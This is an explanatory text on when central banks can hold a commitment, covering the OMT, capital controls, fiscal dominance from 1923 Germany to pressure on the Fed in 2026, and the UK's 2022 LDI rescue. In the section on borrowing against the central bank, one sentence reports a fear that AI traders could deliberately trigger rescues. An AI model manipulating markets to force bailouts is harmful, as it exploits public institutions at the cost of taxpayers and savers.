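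In *The financial and macroeconomic effects of the OMT announcements*, Altavilla, Giannone and Lenza (2016) found that yields on Italian and Spanish two-year bonds fell by about 2 percentage points around the announcements, while German and French yields did not change. The promise therefore seems to have removed a fear about particular countries, since a general loosening of policy would have lowered yields everywhere. The programme was still unused when the ECB first published the study as a working paper (Central Banking, *ECB paper quantifies OMT benefits*).

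A central bank's promise to buy bonds can work even if the bank never buys any. Suppose a government must replace €100 billion of debt this year and can afford at most €5 billion in interest. If lenders trust it, they charge 2 per cent, and the government can easily pay the €2 billion. If they fear a default, they charge 7 per cent, and the government cannot pay the €7 billion. As with some currency pegs, either belief can be self-fulfilling. Now suppose the ECB promises to buy the bonds at a price that gives a yield of 3 per cent. Lenders know that they can always resell at that price, so the interest bill cannot go much above €3 billion and the government can pay. With no default to fear, lenders accept 2 per cent. Nobody sells to the ECB, because the market pays more for the bonds.

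The promise works in this example only because the government can pay at the lower rate. If it could not afford even €2 billion, lenders would sell to the ECB, which would end up owning the debt.

The SNB had also promised unlimited purchases and made hardly any for about two years. The important difference was that the SNB had less to lose by breaking its promise. It could drop its floor and still have the franc and control of Swiss interest rates. If the ECB had let the euro break up, it would have lost the currency it existed to manage, so traders had good reason to believe that it would buy. The ECB also never named a yield that it would defend, which left traders without a clear target. Still, nobody has ever tested the programme. Traders might have trusted it less after the first few hundred billion euros of purchases, or after a quarrel over whether a government had met the programme's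 conditions.

### Powers other than money

A central bank or government can also make selling very expensive, or forbid it. On 16 September 1992, the day sterling left the ERM, Sweden's central bank, the Riksbank, raised its overnight lending rate to 500 per cent to defend the krona. Borrowing kronor for a week at that rate costs nearly 10 per cent, enough to deter most traders who did not expect a devaluation within days.

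The krona survived that attack. But Swedish banks had to borrow overnight too, and the country was already in a deep recession and a banking crisis, so the Riksbank soon brought the rate down. When the selling resumed in November, the Riksbank did not raise the rate to 500 per cent again, and on 19 November it let the krona float, a step the extreme rate had delayed by two months.

Malaysia used legal restrictions to defend its currency. At the start of September 1998 it fixed the ringgit at 3.80 to the US dollar and imposed capital controls that at first almost halted trading in the currency, the South China Morning Post reported. The controls shut down the offshore market where speculators had borrowed ringgit, and foreigners who sold Malaysian shares had to wait a year to take their money out. Malaysia could then cut interest rates without setting off a rush to sell ringgit. It kept the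 peg until 2005.

Controls like these cause problems that outlast the crisis. Investors who were once unable to withdraw their money will want a higher return before they come back. Officials also have to distinguish payments for real imports from disguised capital flight, since companies can get money out by overstating what they paid a foreign supplier. How much the controls helped is also unclear, because South Korea and Thailand recovered at about the same time without them.

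Malaysia's controls could only block transactions in the currency market, but they let the central bank steer the domestic economy again by setting interest rates to suit it. Sweden's 500 per cent interest rate gave its central bank no such freedom. It amounted to a temporary ban on borrowing kronor, for Swedish businesses as well as speculators.

Hong Kong tried a veto alongside its share purchases and found it hard to use. Many investors who sold shares on 28 August did not own them and had two days to find some to deliver. The HKMA wanted the clearing house, which settles share trades, to enforce that deadline by buying the missing shares at the sellers' expense. This could have ruined some speculators. But 244 brokerages, nearly half of Hong Kong's brokerages, missed the deadline, and the sellers got three more days. Strict enforcement might have brought down many of the local firms the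 authorities were trying to protect. The stock exchange did suspend short-selling in three companies that made up about half the index.

### Buying yen without a promise

Japan supported the yen in 2024 without promising to hold a particular rate, so it could stop without breaking its word. Its finance ministry bought about 15 trillion yen, worth roughly $100 billion, in two campaigns, one in the spring and one in July. The purchases used less than a tenth of Japan's foreign reserves. Because the ministry chose when to buy and how much, traders could not count on selling yen to it at a fixed price, as they had been able to sell pounds to the Bank of England.

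But without a promise, traders also had no reason to expect the yen to stay where the ministry had put it. After the spring purchases the yen rose, then fell to a new low by early July. It recovered strongly after the second campaign, but the Bank of Japan also raised its interest rate on 31 July, and weak American economic figures pulled the dollar down soon afterwards. The ministry probably made betting against the yen riskier, while Japanese and American interest rates had more effect on the exchange rate.

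### The five questions

Neither the Swiss nor the Australian central bank stopped for lack of money. Hong Kong won with most of its reserves unspent, though it needed large reserves to buy HK$79 billion of shares in one day. Sweden came closest to running out, because it was using foreign currency to hold up its own.

The consequences of continuing explain much more, and few of them were financial. The RBA would have had to give up its freedom to fight inflation to defend a bond yield. The SNB feared losing control of its balance sheet, although it later lived with a much bigger one. Hong Kong prided itself on free markets, and many of its officials hated the result they accepted. By some analysts' estimates, its government ended up with about a third of the traded shares in the index companies.

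The RBA acted too late. Its board later agreed that it should have discussed in advance what to do if the target lost credibility quickly. The SNB moved fast. It decided in mid-December to leave its policy unchanged and dropped the floor a month later. Hong Kong's officials saw the number of open futures contracts rise from 59,000 at the end of 1997 to 98,000 in July 1998 but were not sure what the increase meant. They still acted in time, partly because the speculators did not expect them to buy shares.

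The speculators correctly predicted how the currency board would respond to an attack, but wrongly assumed that the Hong Kong Monetary Authority would do nothing else. In Australia, the central bank prepared carefully for a weak recovery but mistakenly gave too little thought to a strong one.

Speculators in Hong Kong and lenders in Australia both got around the central bank. The speculators avoided the high interest rates by borrowing early, so the HKMA had to intervene in a market where it had never traded. The Australian lenders based their loan rates on swap rates, and the RBA did not enter the swap market. A target for swap rates would have affected borrowers more directly, but the RBA would have needed to trade on a far larger scale to control those rates, because traders can write new swap contracts without limit.

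## Fiscal dominance: when government debt decides monetary policy

Australia's central bank chose its own target for bond yields and dropped it when inflation rose. The Fed also capped yields on US government bonds, from 1942 to 1951, but it did so because the Treasury wanted to borrow cheaply. The Fed had to fight the president in public to end the cap.

Economists call it fiscal dominance when the government's need for finance decides monetary policy. The treasury overpowers the central bank, and the bond market determines how much help the treasury needs, which rises when investors demand more interest. This can happen even if the central bank keeps every legal power it had before.

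### The arithmetic of debt and money

Each year a government has to cover its primary deficit (the deficit before interest) and the interest on its debt. It can sell more bonds to the public or have the central bank create money. Sargent and Wallace (1981), in *Some Unpleasant Monetarist Arithmetic*, built their argument on this identity. With everything measured as a share of GDP, the yearly change in debt is roughly:

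Δ*b* = *d* + (*r* − *g*)*b* − *s*

Here *b* is debt held by the public, *d* is the primary deficit, *r* is the interest rate, *g* is the growth rate of GDP, and *s* is the money the central bank creates for the government. Growth matters because the same debt is a smaller share of a larger economy.

Suppose debt is 100 per cent of GDP, the interest rate is 2 points above growth, and the primary deficit is 2 per cent of GDP. To hold the debt ratio steady, the central bank has to create money worth 2 + 2 = 4 per cent of GDP a year. If it refuses in order to keep inflation low, the government sells bonds instead, and debt reaches 140 per cent of GDP after about nine years. If investors will not hold more than that, the central bank then has to create 2 + 2.8 = 4.8 per cent of GDP a year, so inflation ends up higher than if the bank had given in at the start.

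Central banks normally earn little from creating money. If people hold cash worth 8 per cent of GDP, and their holdings grow by 4 per cent a year, new notes bring in about 0.3 per cent of GDP a year. Settlement balances add little now that central banks pay interest on them. If a central bank finances the government by creating balances that pay 4 per cent, the government has in effect borrowed overnight at 4 per cent.

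Raising more than this takes high inflation, which makes people hold less money. Suppose they would hold money worth 10 per cent of GDP if its quantity were constant, and that they hold 0.5 per cent of GDP less for every 10 points of money growth. If new money each year equals 80 per cent of the average stock, people hold 6 per cent of GDP, and the government gets 0.8 × 6 = 4.8 per cent. The same calculation for other levels of debt gives:

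| Debt (per cent of GDP) | Money needed each year (per cent of GDP) | New money as a share of the average stock |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.0 | 55 per cent |
| 140 | 4.8 | 80 per cent |
| 150 | 5.0 | 100 per cent |
| 160 | 5.2 | No steady rate is enough |

Inflation runs slightly below the rate of money growth because a growing economy uses some of the extra money. Above 150 per cent, the government in this example can get what it needs only temporarily, by creating money faster than people expect.

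Tight money can even raise inflation immediately. If people foresee the later inflation, they get rid of their money now, which pushes up prices, much as traders in Krugman's 1979 model attack a peg before the reserves are gone. Sargent and Wallace gave a "spectacular" example of this. Werning's *Recalculating Sargent and Wallace's "Some Unpleasant Monetarist Arithmetic"* (2024) recasts their model in terms of interest rates and income from money creation, and offers a variant of the example that strengthens their conclusions.

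### Who has to give way

The identity does not determine whether the treasury or the central bank adjusts. Buiter points out in *Comment on T.J. Sargent and N. Wallace* that the result depends on the government moving first and the central bank following. If the central bank could commit never to finance the government, the treasury would have to adjust. In the example, it would need to turn its primary deficit of 2 per cent into a surplus of 2 per cent, or of 2.8 per cent if it waited until debt reached 140 per cent. Economists often compare this to a game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. Neither institution can easily prove that it will not give way, and a default would hurt both.

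Darby (1984), in *Some Pleasant Monetarist Arithmetic*, makes a more basic objection. In the United States, the return on government bonds after tax and inflation had usually been well below the growth rate of the economy. If the return is 1 percentage point below the growth rate, a government can run a primary deficit of 2 per cent of GDP for ever without help from the central bank. Its debt rises towards 200 per cent of GDP, where the gap between growth and the return lowers the debt ratio by 2 points a year, offsetting the deficit.

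This is a good reason not to treat every deficit as future inflation. But the gap between interest and growth may itself depend on the debt. Investors may want a higher return to hold government bonds worth twice the country's GDP than to hold half as much, and a small increase is enough to make the debt-to-GDP ratio rise without limit. *Is It Time for Some Unpleasant Monetarist Arithmetic?* (Andolfatto, 2021) uses a model to explain how low inflation, low interest rates and large primary deficits can exist together, as they did in several rich countries in the 2010s. The model still supports the original warning that a central bank may be unable to set long-run inflation without the government's support.

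### Active and passive policies

Leeper (1991), in *Equilibria under 'active' and 'passive' monetary and fiscal policies*, classifies policies as active or passive by how they respond to changes in government debt. Bai and Leeper (2017) describe an active authority as free to pursue its own objective and a passive one as having to support what the active one does.

A central bank is usually called active if it raises its policy rate by more than any rise in inflation. If inflation goes up by 1 point, an active central bank might raise its rate by 1.5 points, and a passive one by 0.5. A government is called passive if it raises taxes enough to pay for extra debt. Suppose debt unexpectedly increases by $100 billion and the interest rate after inflation is 3 per cent. A passive government might raise taxes by $5 billion a year, which covers the $3 billion of interest and gradually repays the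 debt. An active one might raise them by $1 billion, or not at all.

| Central bank | Government | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Active | Passive | The central bank controls inflation, and taxes pay for the debt |
| Passive | Active | Inflation adjusts until the government can afford its debt |
| Passive | Passive | Many paths of inflation are possible |
| Active | Active | Debt grows without limit, so the policies cannot last |

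Fiscal dominance is the combination of a passive central bank and an active government. Suppose people hold $100 billion of government bonds and expect future budget surpluses worth $100 billion. The government then cuts taxes permanently, and the expected surpluses fall to $80 billion. Bondholders have more income after tax and no reason to save it for later tax rises, so they spend it, and prices go up. Once prices have risen by 25 per cent, the bonds are worth $80 billion at the old prices, which matches the surpluses. Prices rise here without the large-scale money printing that the government uses to pay its bills in Sargent and Wallace's account.

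Some economists reject this reasoning. They say that a government, like a household, has to live within its means whatever the price level, so its budget cannot determine prices. Others have shown that the results in the table depend on how a model treats money. In some models, an active central bank allows several outcomes and a passive central bank allows just one.

It is also hard to tell from the data which combination a country has, a problem that *Understanding Inflation as a Joint Monetary-Fiscal Phenomenon* (Leeper and Leith, 2016) discusses. If debt stayed under control, either higher taxes or higher prices could have kept it there. To know whether the central bank or the government was in charge, an economist would have to know what each would have done if the other had refused to give way.

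### The American cap on bond yields

In April 1942, a few months after the United States entered the Second World War, the Fed agreed to hold the yield on three-month Treasury bills at 0.375 per cent. It also kept the yield on long-term government bonds at or below 2.5 per cent, though no statute required either policy. The Fed bought whatever private investors would not hold at those yields, and its holdings of government debt rose from about $2.3 billion at the end of 1941 to $24.3 billion at the end of 1945. Because the Fed in effect guaranteed the price of long-term bonds, investors had little reason to hold bills that paid so much less, and they sold most of them to the Fed.

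Wartime price controls held inflation down until 1946. In the year to June 1947, consumer prices rose nearly 18 per cent, so an investor who earned 2.5 per cent on a bond lost about 13 per cent in real terms. The Fed stopped fixing the bill rate that July, but the Treasury still wanted it to support long-term bonds.

The public's holdings of government debt fell from 106 per cent of GDP in 1946 to about 65 per cent in 1951. Inflation caused part of the fall, along with economic growth and budget surpluses in some years. The surpluses distinguish this episode from Sargent and Wallace's example, in which the government runs a permanent deficit. The Treasury mainly needed to refinance old debt at low interest rates. The cap on bond yields did not always cause inflation, and prices fell in 1949 while it was in force. But whenever inflation rose, the Fed could do little about it without letting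 bond yields rise.

The Korean War made this problem urgent. By February 1951 consumer prices were more than 9 per cent higher than a year earlier. President Harry Truman wanted to keep the cap, and on 31 January he called the Fed's whole policy committee to the White House. Afterwards the administration announced that the committee had promised to keep supporting the bonds. Marriner Eccles, a former Fed chairman who still sat on its board, gave reporters the committee's own record of the meeting, which contained no such promise.

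The Treasury and the Fed announced an agreement, known as the Accord, on 4 March 1951. The Treasury offered holders of certain 2.5 per cent bonds a new bond that paid 2.75 per cent but could not be sold on the market, which reduced the number of bonds that investors might dump. The Fed soon stopped defending a fixed yield, though Congress had not given it any new power. Some influential senators had come to support the Fed, and the dispute had become too public for the White House to win quietly.

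### Turkey's rate cuts

In September 2021 Turkey's central bank began to cut its policy rate from 19 per cent, although inflation was slightly higher. The rate fell to 14 per cent by December and 8.5 per cent by February 2023. Inflation reached 85.5 per cent in October 2022. Savings that had earned 14 per cent over the previous year had lost more than a third of their purchasing power.

The central bank was following the wishes of President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, who maintained that high interest rates cause inflation. Erdoğan had dismissed three governors in less than two years. He dismissed the last, Naci Ağbal, in March 2021, two days after Ağbal raised the rate by 2 percentage points.

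The lira lost 44 per cent of its value against the dollar in 2021. That December, the government promised to compensate savers who kept their money in special lira deposits if the currency fell by more than the interest they earned. This slowed the rush into dollars but left the state to pay for any further fall in the lira. The central bank took over most of the cost and reported a loss of 818 billion lira for 2023.

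After winning re-election in May 2023, Erdoğan appointed a new finance minister and a new governor, Hafize Gaye Erkan, who raised the rate to 42.5 per cent by the end of the year. Erkan resigned in February 2024, and the next governor, Fatih Karahan, raised the rate to 50 per cent in March. Inflation still climbed back to about 75 per cent that May before it started to fall.

Turkey is a poor example of Sargent and Wallace's arithmetic. Government debt was only about 40 per cent of GDP in 2021, so investors were not refusing to hold more of it. Erdoğan wanted cheap credit and faster growth before an election. This was political control of a central bank, which a government can impose without having a debt problem.

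### Germany in 1923

Germany's government had a debt problem after the First World War, which it had financed largely by borrowing, and it also owed reparations. When French and Belgian troops occupied the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region, in January 1923, the government also paid workers there to strike. It covered its deficit by selling treasury bills to the Reichsbank, the central bank, which created marks to buy them. Prices rose almost 300-fold in October alone, and by late November a dollar cost 4.2 trillion marks, up from about 18,000 in January.

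Inflation on this scale also destroys tax revenue. If prices double every four days, a tax bill paid four weeks late is worth 1/128 of its original value. The deficit therefore grows in real terms, and the government needs even more new money. In September the Reichsbank raised its lending rate to 90 per cent a year, but within weeks a borrower could repay such a loan with almost worthless marks.

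The Reichsbank had been legally independent since May 1922, when Germany changed the law under pressure from the Allies, so it could have refused to buy the government's bills. But its president, Rudolf Havenstein, blamed the inflation on reparations and the falling exchange rate, and did not want to leave the government without money during a foreign occupation.

In November 1923 an institution separate from the Reichsbank issued a new currency, the Rentenmark, under a strict limit on what it could lend to the government. The Reichsbank stopped buying treasury bills, and the government dismissed a large share of its employees. One Rentenmark was worth a trillion old marks, so a war debt of 154 billion marks was now worth about 15 pfennigs in the new currency. Prices stabilised within weeks even though the quantity of money kept growing. Sargent later argued that people became willing to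 hold money again because they saw that the government's finances had changed.

### Pressure on the Federal Reserve

In the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, the US government paid about $970 billion in net interest, or 3.2 per cent of GDP. Debt held by the public was roughly 100 per cent of GDP, and the primary deficit was about 2.7 per cent. These figures are close to those in the first example, but the average interest rate on the debt, a little over 3 per cent, was below nominal GDP growth of about 5 per cent, so Darby's condition still held. The gap between the two rates is shrinking as the government replaces old bonds with new ones that pay higher interest.

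President Donald Trump has linked the Fed's policy rate to the government's interest costs. In July 2025 he wrote that the rate was at least 3 percentage points too high, and that each point cost the country $360 billion a year. The government would save about that much only if the interest rate on all its debt fell by a point. But the Fed sets the overnight rate, and if investors thought a cut would bring inflation, they could demand more interest on long-term bonds.

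In August 2025 Trump announced he was firing Lisa Cook, a member of the Fed's board, over allegations, which she denies, that she made false statements on mortgage applications. He had spent months pressing the Fed to cut rates and had repeatedly threatened to fire both Cook and the chair, Jerome Powell, according to Axios' *What the Supreme Court has said about Trump's ability to fire Fed officials* (2025). Prosecutors later began investigating Powell, who said the real reason was the Fed's reluctance to cut rates faster. City AM's *Bank of England's Bailey* reports that all of Powell's living predecessors objected, and that about 11 heads of central banks declared their "full solidarity".

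On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court voted five to four to let Cook stay in office while the case continues. It ruled on the narrow ground that the president had not given Cook proper notice or a chance to respond, as Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Blocks President From Firing Federal Reserve Governor Lisa Cook* (2026) explains. The law allows a president to remove a Fed governor only "for cause", and the Court said the cause should be "substantial" but did not define it. The Court also did not decide whether this protection is constitutional, because the government had conceded the point.

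On the same day, the Court made it easier to dismiss members of other independent agencies by voting six to three to overturn the Humphrey's Executor precedent (Mueller, 2026, *Supreme Court says Trump can't fire Fed governor*). The Fed is now an exception to the general rule, and a president who followed the right procedure could test how strong that exception is.

All this is evidence of pressure, but it does not prove that the Treasury's needs decide American monetary policy. The Fed cut its rate three times in late 2025, as Trump wanted, but the labour market was also weakening. In September 2026 it raised the rate, as did the ECB and the Bank of Japan, according to *全球央行独立性为何关键？* (2026), an article from the Chinese business news outlet Yicai (第一财经). A Fed that served the Treasury would probably not have done this, although a Fed under pressure might raise rates later, or by less, than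 it otherwise would. Bond purchases are ambiguous too, because a central bank may buy government debt to stop a market from collapsing, as the Bank of England did in 2022. Stronger evidence would be interest rates that stay low while inflation rises, and a treasury that resists raising them, as in the 1940s.

The strain on government budgets is likely to grow, partly because populations are ageing. Pensions and health care add to the primary deficit, and a smaller workforce slows growth. Both effects push up the debt ratio in Sargent and Wallace's equation. *Demographics force central banks into balancing act* (Mihaljek, 2026) reports on a September 2026 panel, including Charles Goodhart, that discussed the risk this strain poses to central banks' independence.

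Andrew Bailey defended central bank independence in a Zurich lecture on 9 November 2026, listed by the Bank of England as *Central Bank independence in today's world*. He argued that wars in Europe and the Middle East had raised prices while reducing output, and that such conditions strengthen the case for independent central banks, according to EconoTimes' *BoE's Bailey says AI investment poses risks to financial stability*. A government is then tempted to ask for lower rates just when higher ones are needed to control inflation. Bailey added that an independent central bank's legitimacy depends on serving and answering to the whole population. At the conference that Yicai covered, Jacob Frenkel, a former governor of the Bank of Israel, similarly said that independence lets a central bank carry out the task the government has given it, but does not put it above the government.

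Legal independence can prevent a minister from setting the interest rate, but the government still has to finance its deficit. The Reichsbank gained legal independence in 1922, but this changed little because the government still depended on the bank to pay its bills.

### The five questions

The central banks in these cases created their own currencies, so they did not run out of money. That is why their governments pressured them. Turkey is a partial exception because its central bank also sold foreign reserves, which it could not create, to slow the lira's fall. By mid-2023, its foreign currency holdings, not counting what it had borrowed through swaps, were smaller than its foreign currency debts.

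High costs explain the American and German cases better, although much of the cost would have fallen on the government. If the Fed had let yields rise in 1947, the Treasury would have paid more on an enormous debt, and the bonds people had bought to support the war would have fallen in price. If the Reichsbank had stopped buying bills in early 1923, the government might have been unable to pay its employees. In Turkey, a governor who raised rates could expect to be dismissed, so the outcome depended mainly on who had the power to dismiss the central bank's leaders.

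The Fed acted late, nearly four years after inflation had peaked. In Sargent and Wallace's example, delay makes the eventual adjustment larger, whether the government or the central bank gives way, because the debt keeps growing in the meantime.

Havenstein and Erdoğan both misread the cause of inflation, and each had a theory that excused the policy he preferred. By contrast, many Fed officials knew by 1950 that they could not control inflation and hold down bond yields at the same time.

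Germans and Turks also avoided using their central banks' money. In 1923 German towns and companies issued their own emergency money, and people priced goods in dollars or gold. In Turkey, foreign currency made up more than half of bank deposits by the end of 2021. When people hold less of the national currency, a government has to create it faster to raise the same amount in real terms, so switching to other money made inflation worse for everyone who still used the national currency.

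## Financial dominance: when fragile markets force a rescue

On 22 September 2022 the Bank of England confirmed that it would soon start selling government bonds to help bring down inflation. Six days later it was buying them instead, because pension funds had borrowed so heavily to hold bonds that a sharp fall in prices threatened to bring down the market. This was financial rather than fiscal dominance, since the Bank was not trying to finance the government.

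Brunnermeier uses the term "financial dominance" for cases where a central bank has to cut its interest rate, or forgo a rise it ought to make, to avoid a financial crisis. The threat of a crisis can also force it to buy bonds. The central bank keeps its full authority and can create as much money as it needs, but investors' borrowing has left it only one tolerable way to use these powers.

### Borrowing against the central bank

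Suppose a fund is willing to lose a tenth of its own money on a bad day. If it expects bond prices to fall by at most 1 per cent in a day, it can hold bonds worth ten times its own money and borrow the rest. If the central bank always buys when prices start to slide, the worst daily fall anyone expects might shrink to 0.5 per cent. The fund can then hold bonds worth twenty times its own money and seem just as safe. But a 5 per cent fall, which would have cost it half its money before, now wipes it out.

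If that happens, the fund's lenders sell the bonds they hold as collateral. Prices fall further and ruin other funds, and banks that lose money on those funds may lend less to households and companies. To prevent this, the central bank buys bonds, cuts its interest rate or delays raising it. Investors see that they were right to expect help, so they borrow more next time. Economists call this moral hazard, the tendency to take bigger risks when someone else will bear part of the loss.

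A predictable central bank can get traders to move long-term interest rates for it, but Brunnermeier points out that predictability also makes markets look less risky, which encourages more borrowing. He thinks traders can threaten a central bank with "tighten and the system breaks" only if the system is fragile, so regulators can weaken the threat by making investors rely less on debt. He doubts that a central bank can simply promise not to help. Officials have to decide quickly, often without knowing whether a firm is bankrupt or just short of cash, and they chose to help in 2008 and again when Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023. He also fears that AI traders could deliberately trigger such rescues.

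### British pension funds in 2022

A pension fund that has promised people fixed incomes for decades needs more money today if interest rates fall, because its savings will earn less. Long-term gilts (British government bonds) rise in price when rates fall, so holding them protects the fund. But many pension funds also wanted shares, which they hoped would earn more, and could not afford enough of both. They turned to liability-driven investment (LDI) funds, which borrow to buy gilts. In a letter to Parliament, Cunliffe (2022), the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, put the total invested in LDI strategies at more than £1 trillion.

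LDI funds borrowed largely through repo, in which the borrower sells a bond and promises to buy it back later at a slightly higher price. Cunliffe's letter gives a simplified example of a fund that finances half its gilts this way. With £100 million of gilts, it owes £50 million and has a cushion of £50 million. If gilt prices fall by 30 per cent, its gilts are worth £70 million, it still owes £50 million, and its cushion shrinks to £20 million. To bring its debt back to half the value of its gilts, it has to sell £30 million of gilts or raise £15 million from the pension funds that own it.

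Most of those pension funds had become richer, because higher interest rates reduced the value of their future pension payments by more than they reduced the value of their assets. *Thirteen days in October* (Hauser, 2022), a speech by the official who ran the Bank's market operations, cites an index of British pension schemes whose assets exceeded their liabilities by £129 billion at the end of 2021 and £375 billion at the end of September 2022. The pension funds could usually afford to support their LDI funds but could not raise the cash within a few days. The delay was worst in "pooled" LDI funds, each of which had many small pension funds as investors.

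This borrowing doesn't fit the first step of the mechanism well, because there is little sign that the pension funds were counting on the Bank to rescue them. They borrowed to protect themselves against low interest rates while keeping their shares. A market can become fragile enough to force a rescue even if nobody planned on one.

### Thirteen days of purchases

On Friday 23 September the government announced large tax cuts, and the yield on 30-year gilts rose 0.3 percentage points. LDI managers first warned the Bank that day. The yield rose another 0.5 points on Monday. Taken at face value, the managers' warnings now implied at least £50 billion of extra sales within a short time, in a market for long-term gilts that normally traded £12 billion a day.

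Yields fell on Tuesday morning, then rose 0.67 points by evening. Several managers told the Bank that many of their funds would soon owe more than they owned and would probably have to start closing down the next morning. Bank staff worked through the night on a plan, and the Treasury agreed to cover any losses.

The Bank would have preferred to lend, but Hauser explains that LDI funds needed to reduce their debt and had already pledged or sold most of the collateral they could have offered. Late on Wednesday morning the Bank instead announced that it would buy up to £5 billion of long-term gilts every working day until 14 October, or up to £65 billion over 13 days. The 30-year yield fell by more than a percentage point that day.

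The Bank accepted only £3.7 billion of the £10.4 billion of gilts offered in its first six auctions. *Financial stability buy/sell tools* (Alexander, Fakhoury and colleagues, 2023) describes the secret price limit the Bank used to keep out sellers who did not urgently need cash. For example, if a gilt yielded 4 per cent in the market, the Bank might accept only offers yielding more than 4.01 per cent. Hauser suspects that some traders mistook the scheme for a new round of monetary stimulus, which would explain why yields fell so far. If yields had stayed that low, LDI funds would have had less reason to reduce their debts before the deadline.

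The trouble then moved to index-linked gilts, whose payments rise with inflation. Pension funds owned a large share of them, so when these funds had to sell, there were few other buyers. At first, dealers bought index-linked gilts from LDI funds and sold ordinary gilts to the Bank, but eventually they could take no more index-linked gilts. In a second letter, Cunliffe (2022) reports that the 30-year index-linked yield rose by about 0.6 percentage points on Monday 10 October. The Bank doubled its daily purchase limit to £10 billion that day and began including index-linked gilts in its purchases the next morning. It refused to pay more for them than Monday's closing price.

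On 11 October many traders expected the Bank to extend its deadline. Andrew Bailey told the funds, "You've got three days left now", according to The Spectator Australia. The funds sold more, and three-quarters of all the Bank's purchases came in the final week. When the Bank stopped buying on 14 October, it had bought £19.3 billion of gilts, £12.1 billion of them ordinary and £7.2 billion index-linked.

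The Bank kept to its deadline partly because the government changed course. On 14 October the government replaced the chancellor and cancelled a planned cut in corporation tax, and on the 17th the new chancellor reversed several other measures. LDI funds had also raised tens of billions of pounds by then. Nobody can know whether the Bank would have stayed out of the market if gilt prices had collapsed again on the 17th.

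### The conflict with planned bond sales

The Bank had planned to start its monetary policy gilt sales in the week of 3 October. It started on 1 November instead, cut the amount planned for the last quarter of the year by a third, and at first left out long-term gilts. So the crisis changed the timing and content of its monetary policy, but only for a few months. Hauser argues that the rescue helped the fight against inflation, because the committee that sets interest rates did not have to worry about a market collapse.

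Buiter and Sibert think both the Bank's financial stability committee and its interest rate committee should have approved the bond purchases, because such purchases affect monetary policy whatever their purpose. According to Cunliffe's first letter, the financial stability committee recommended action, while the interest rate committee received a briefing. If buying bonds to calm a market also loosens monetary policy, the interest rate committee no longer fully controls that policy.

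### The Federal Reserve in March 2020

The Fed had faced a similar problem on a much larger scale. Investors usually buy US government bonds, or Treasuries, in a crisis, and as Covid-19 spread in early March 2020, their buying pushed the ten-year yield down to a record low of 0.55 per cent. By 18 March it had jumped to 1.20 per cent. Fleming, Liu and colleagues (2022) trace the reversal to a rush for cash. Foreign investors, including central banks, sold record amounts of Treasuries, and mutual funds sold them to repay customers withdrawing money.

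Hedge funds sold too, because of a strategy called the basis trade. A fund buys $100 million of Treasuries and sells futures, contracts to deliver such bonds later at a price fixed today. If the futures price is higher by 0.05 per cent after interest, the fund makes $50,000. Hedge funds borrow as much as 99 per cent of the cost of the bonds, according to *Safeguarding the Treasury Market* (Kashyap and Stein, 2026). A fund that borrowed that much would earn 5 per cent on $1 million of its own money. The futures exchange also requires a deposit, which goes up when prices become volatile. If the deposit rose by 1 per cent of the bonds' value, this fund would have to put in another $1 million. If it could not find the money, it would have to sell the bonds.

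Dealers normally buy from such sellers and hold the Treasuries until other customers want them. But they already held a lot, and regulations introduced after the 2008 crisis make large holdings expensive for them. By mid-March they could not keep up with the selling.

On 15 March the Fed cut its policy rate to almost zero and promised to buy at least $500 billion of Treasuries and $200 billion of mortgage bonds. On the 23rd it dropped the figures and said it would buy "in the amounts needed". Its purchases soon passed $100 billion a day. Between March and June it bought about $1.6 trillion of Treasuries and $700 billion of mortgage bonds, according to the BIS. Trading conditions improved markedly after each announcement, but so much else was happening that the effect of the purchases is hard to isolate.

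The extent to which hedge funds caused the crisis is disputed. *Hedge Funds and the Treasury Cash-Futures Disconnect* (2021) concludes that their sales probably resulted from the turmoil, and that the Fed may have acted before the sales could make it much worse. Fleming and colleagues report an argument that the rescue created little moral hazard, because nobody had expected a pandemic and such shocks are rare. But the Financial Stability Board, an international body of regulators, feared that investors would be less careful in future.

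Hedge funds had rebuilt the basis trade by 2023, according to Axios' *A Wall Street trade that roiled COVID-era markets is back* (2023). Moral hazard would predict this, but *Treasury Market Dysfunction and the Role of the Central Bank* (Kashyap, Stein and colleagues, 2025) offers another explanation. Pension funds and insurers like to hold Treasury futures because these tie up less money than bonds, and their demand raises futures prices, which makes the trade profitable. The paper's model also implies that the market can become more fragile as the government issues more debt. Both explanations may be right. The gap between futures and bond prices attracts hedge funds to the trade, and the expectation of a rescue may make borrowing 99 per cent of the money for it look safe to them and their lenders.

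### Surrender, or a lender of last resort at work?

The journalist Walter Bagehot argued in 1873 that in a panic a central bank should lend freely to sound firms, against good collateral and at a high interest rate. This is called acting as a lender of last resort, and Congress created the Fed partly to do it. Seen this way, a rescue shows chokepoint authority at its strongest, because only the central bank can create enough money to end the panic. In autumn 2022 the Bank of England spent less than a third of the amount it first announced. It chose which gilts to buy, at what price and until when, and the LDI funds had to find new capital or sell on poor terms. *Looking through a glass onion* (Hauser, 2023) argues that the old principles still apply after that autumn, but that central banks need new tools to apply them to firms other than banks.

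Bagehot's rule for lending fits 2022 only in part. The Bank of England bought bonds, which relieved the sellers of the risk that prices would fall, whereas a loan against the bonds would have left them with that risk. Many LDI funds were also close to insolvency, although the pension funds behind them were mostly sound.

The harder objection is that a central bank can choose the terms of a rescue without being free to refuse it. On the evening of 27 September the Bank believed that refusing would set off a collapse. Some pension experts thought this danger was exaggerated, according to Pensions Expert's *BoE acted to prevent a gilt market fire sale MPs told*. If they were right, the Bank was freer to refuse than it realised.

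A central bank's actions after the panic are better evidence of whether it is still in control. If it is, it should sell the bonds once markets recover and raise interest rates when inflation requires it. If it acts out of fear of another crash, it will keep the bonds and leave rates too low, and investors will go on borrowing more.

By this standard, the Bank of England remained in control. It sold all £19.3 billion of the gilts between 29 November 2022 and 12 January 2023, accepting only bids above the market price. It raised its policy rate from 2.25 to 3 per cent on 3 November 2022, less than three weeks after its last purchase, and to 5.25 per cent by August 2023.

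The American record is more mixed. The Fed kept adding about $120 billion of bonds a month long after markets had recovered, and began to slow its purchases only in November 2021. Its stated reasons had shifted from keeping markets working to supporting the economy, which is why Kashyap and Stein call the purchases too blunt a tool. It kept its policy rate near zero until March 2022, when inflation was about 8 per cent. But many Fed officials had expected inflation to fade by itself and wanted employment to recover, so the delay does not show that they feared a crash. The Fed then raised its rate by 5.25 percentage points in 16 months, which a central bank under firm financial dominance would not have risked.

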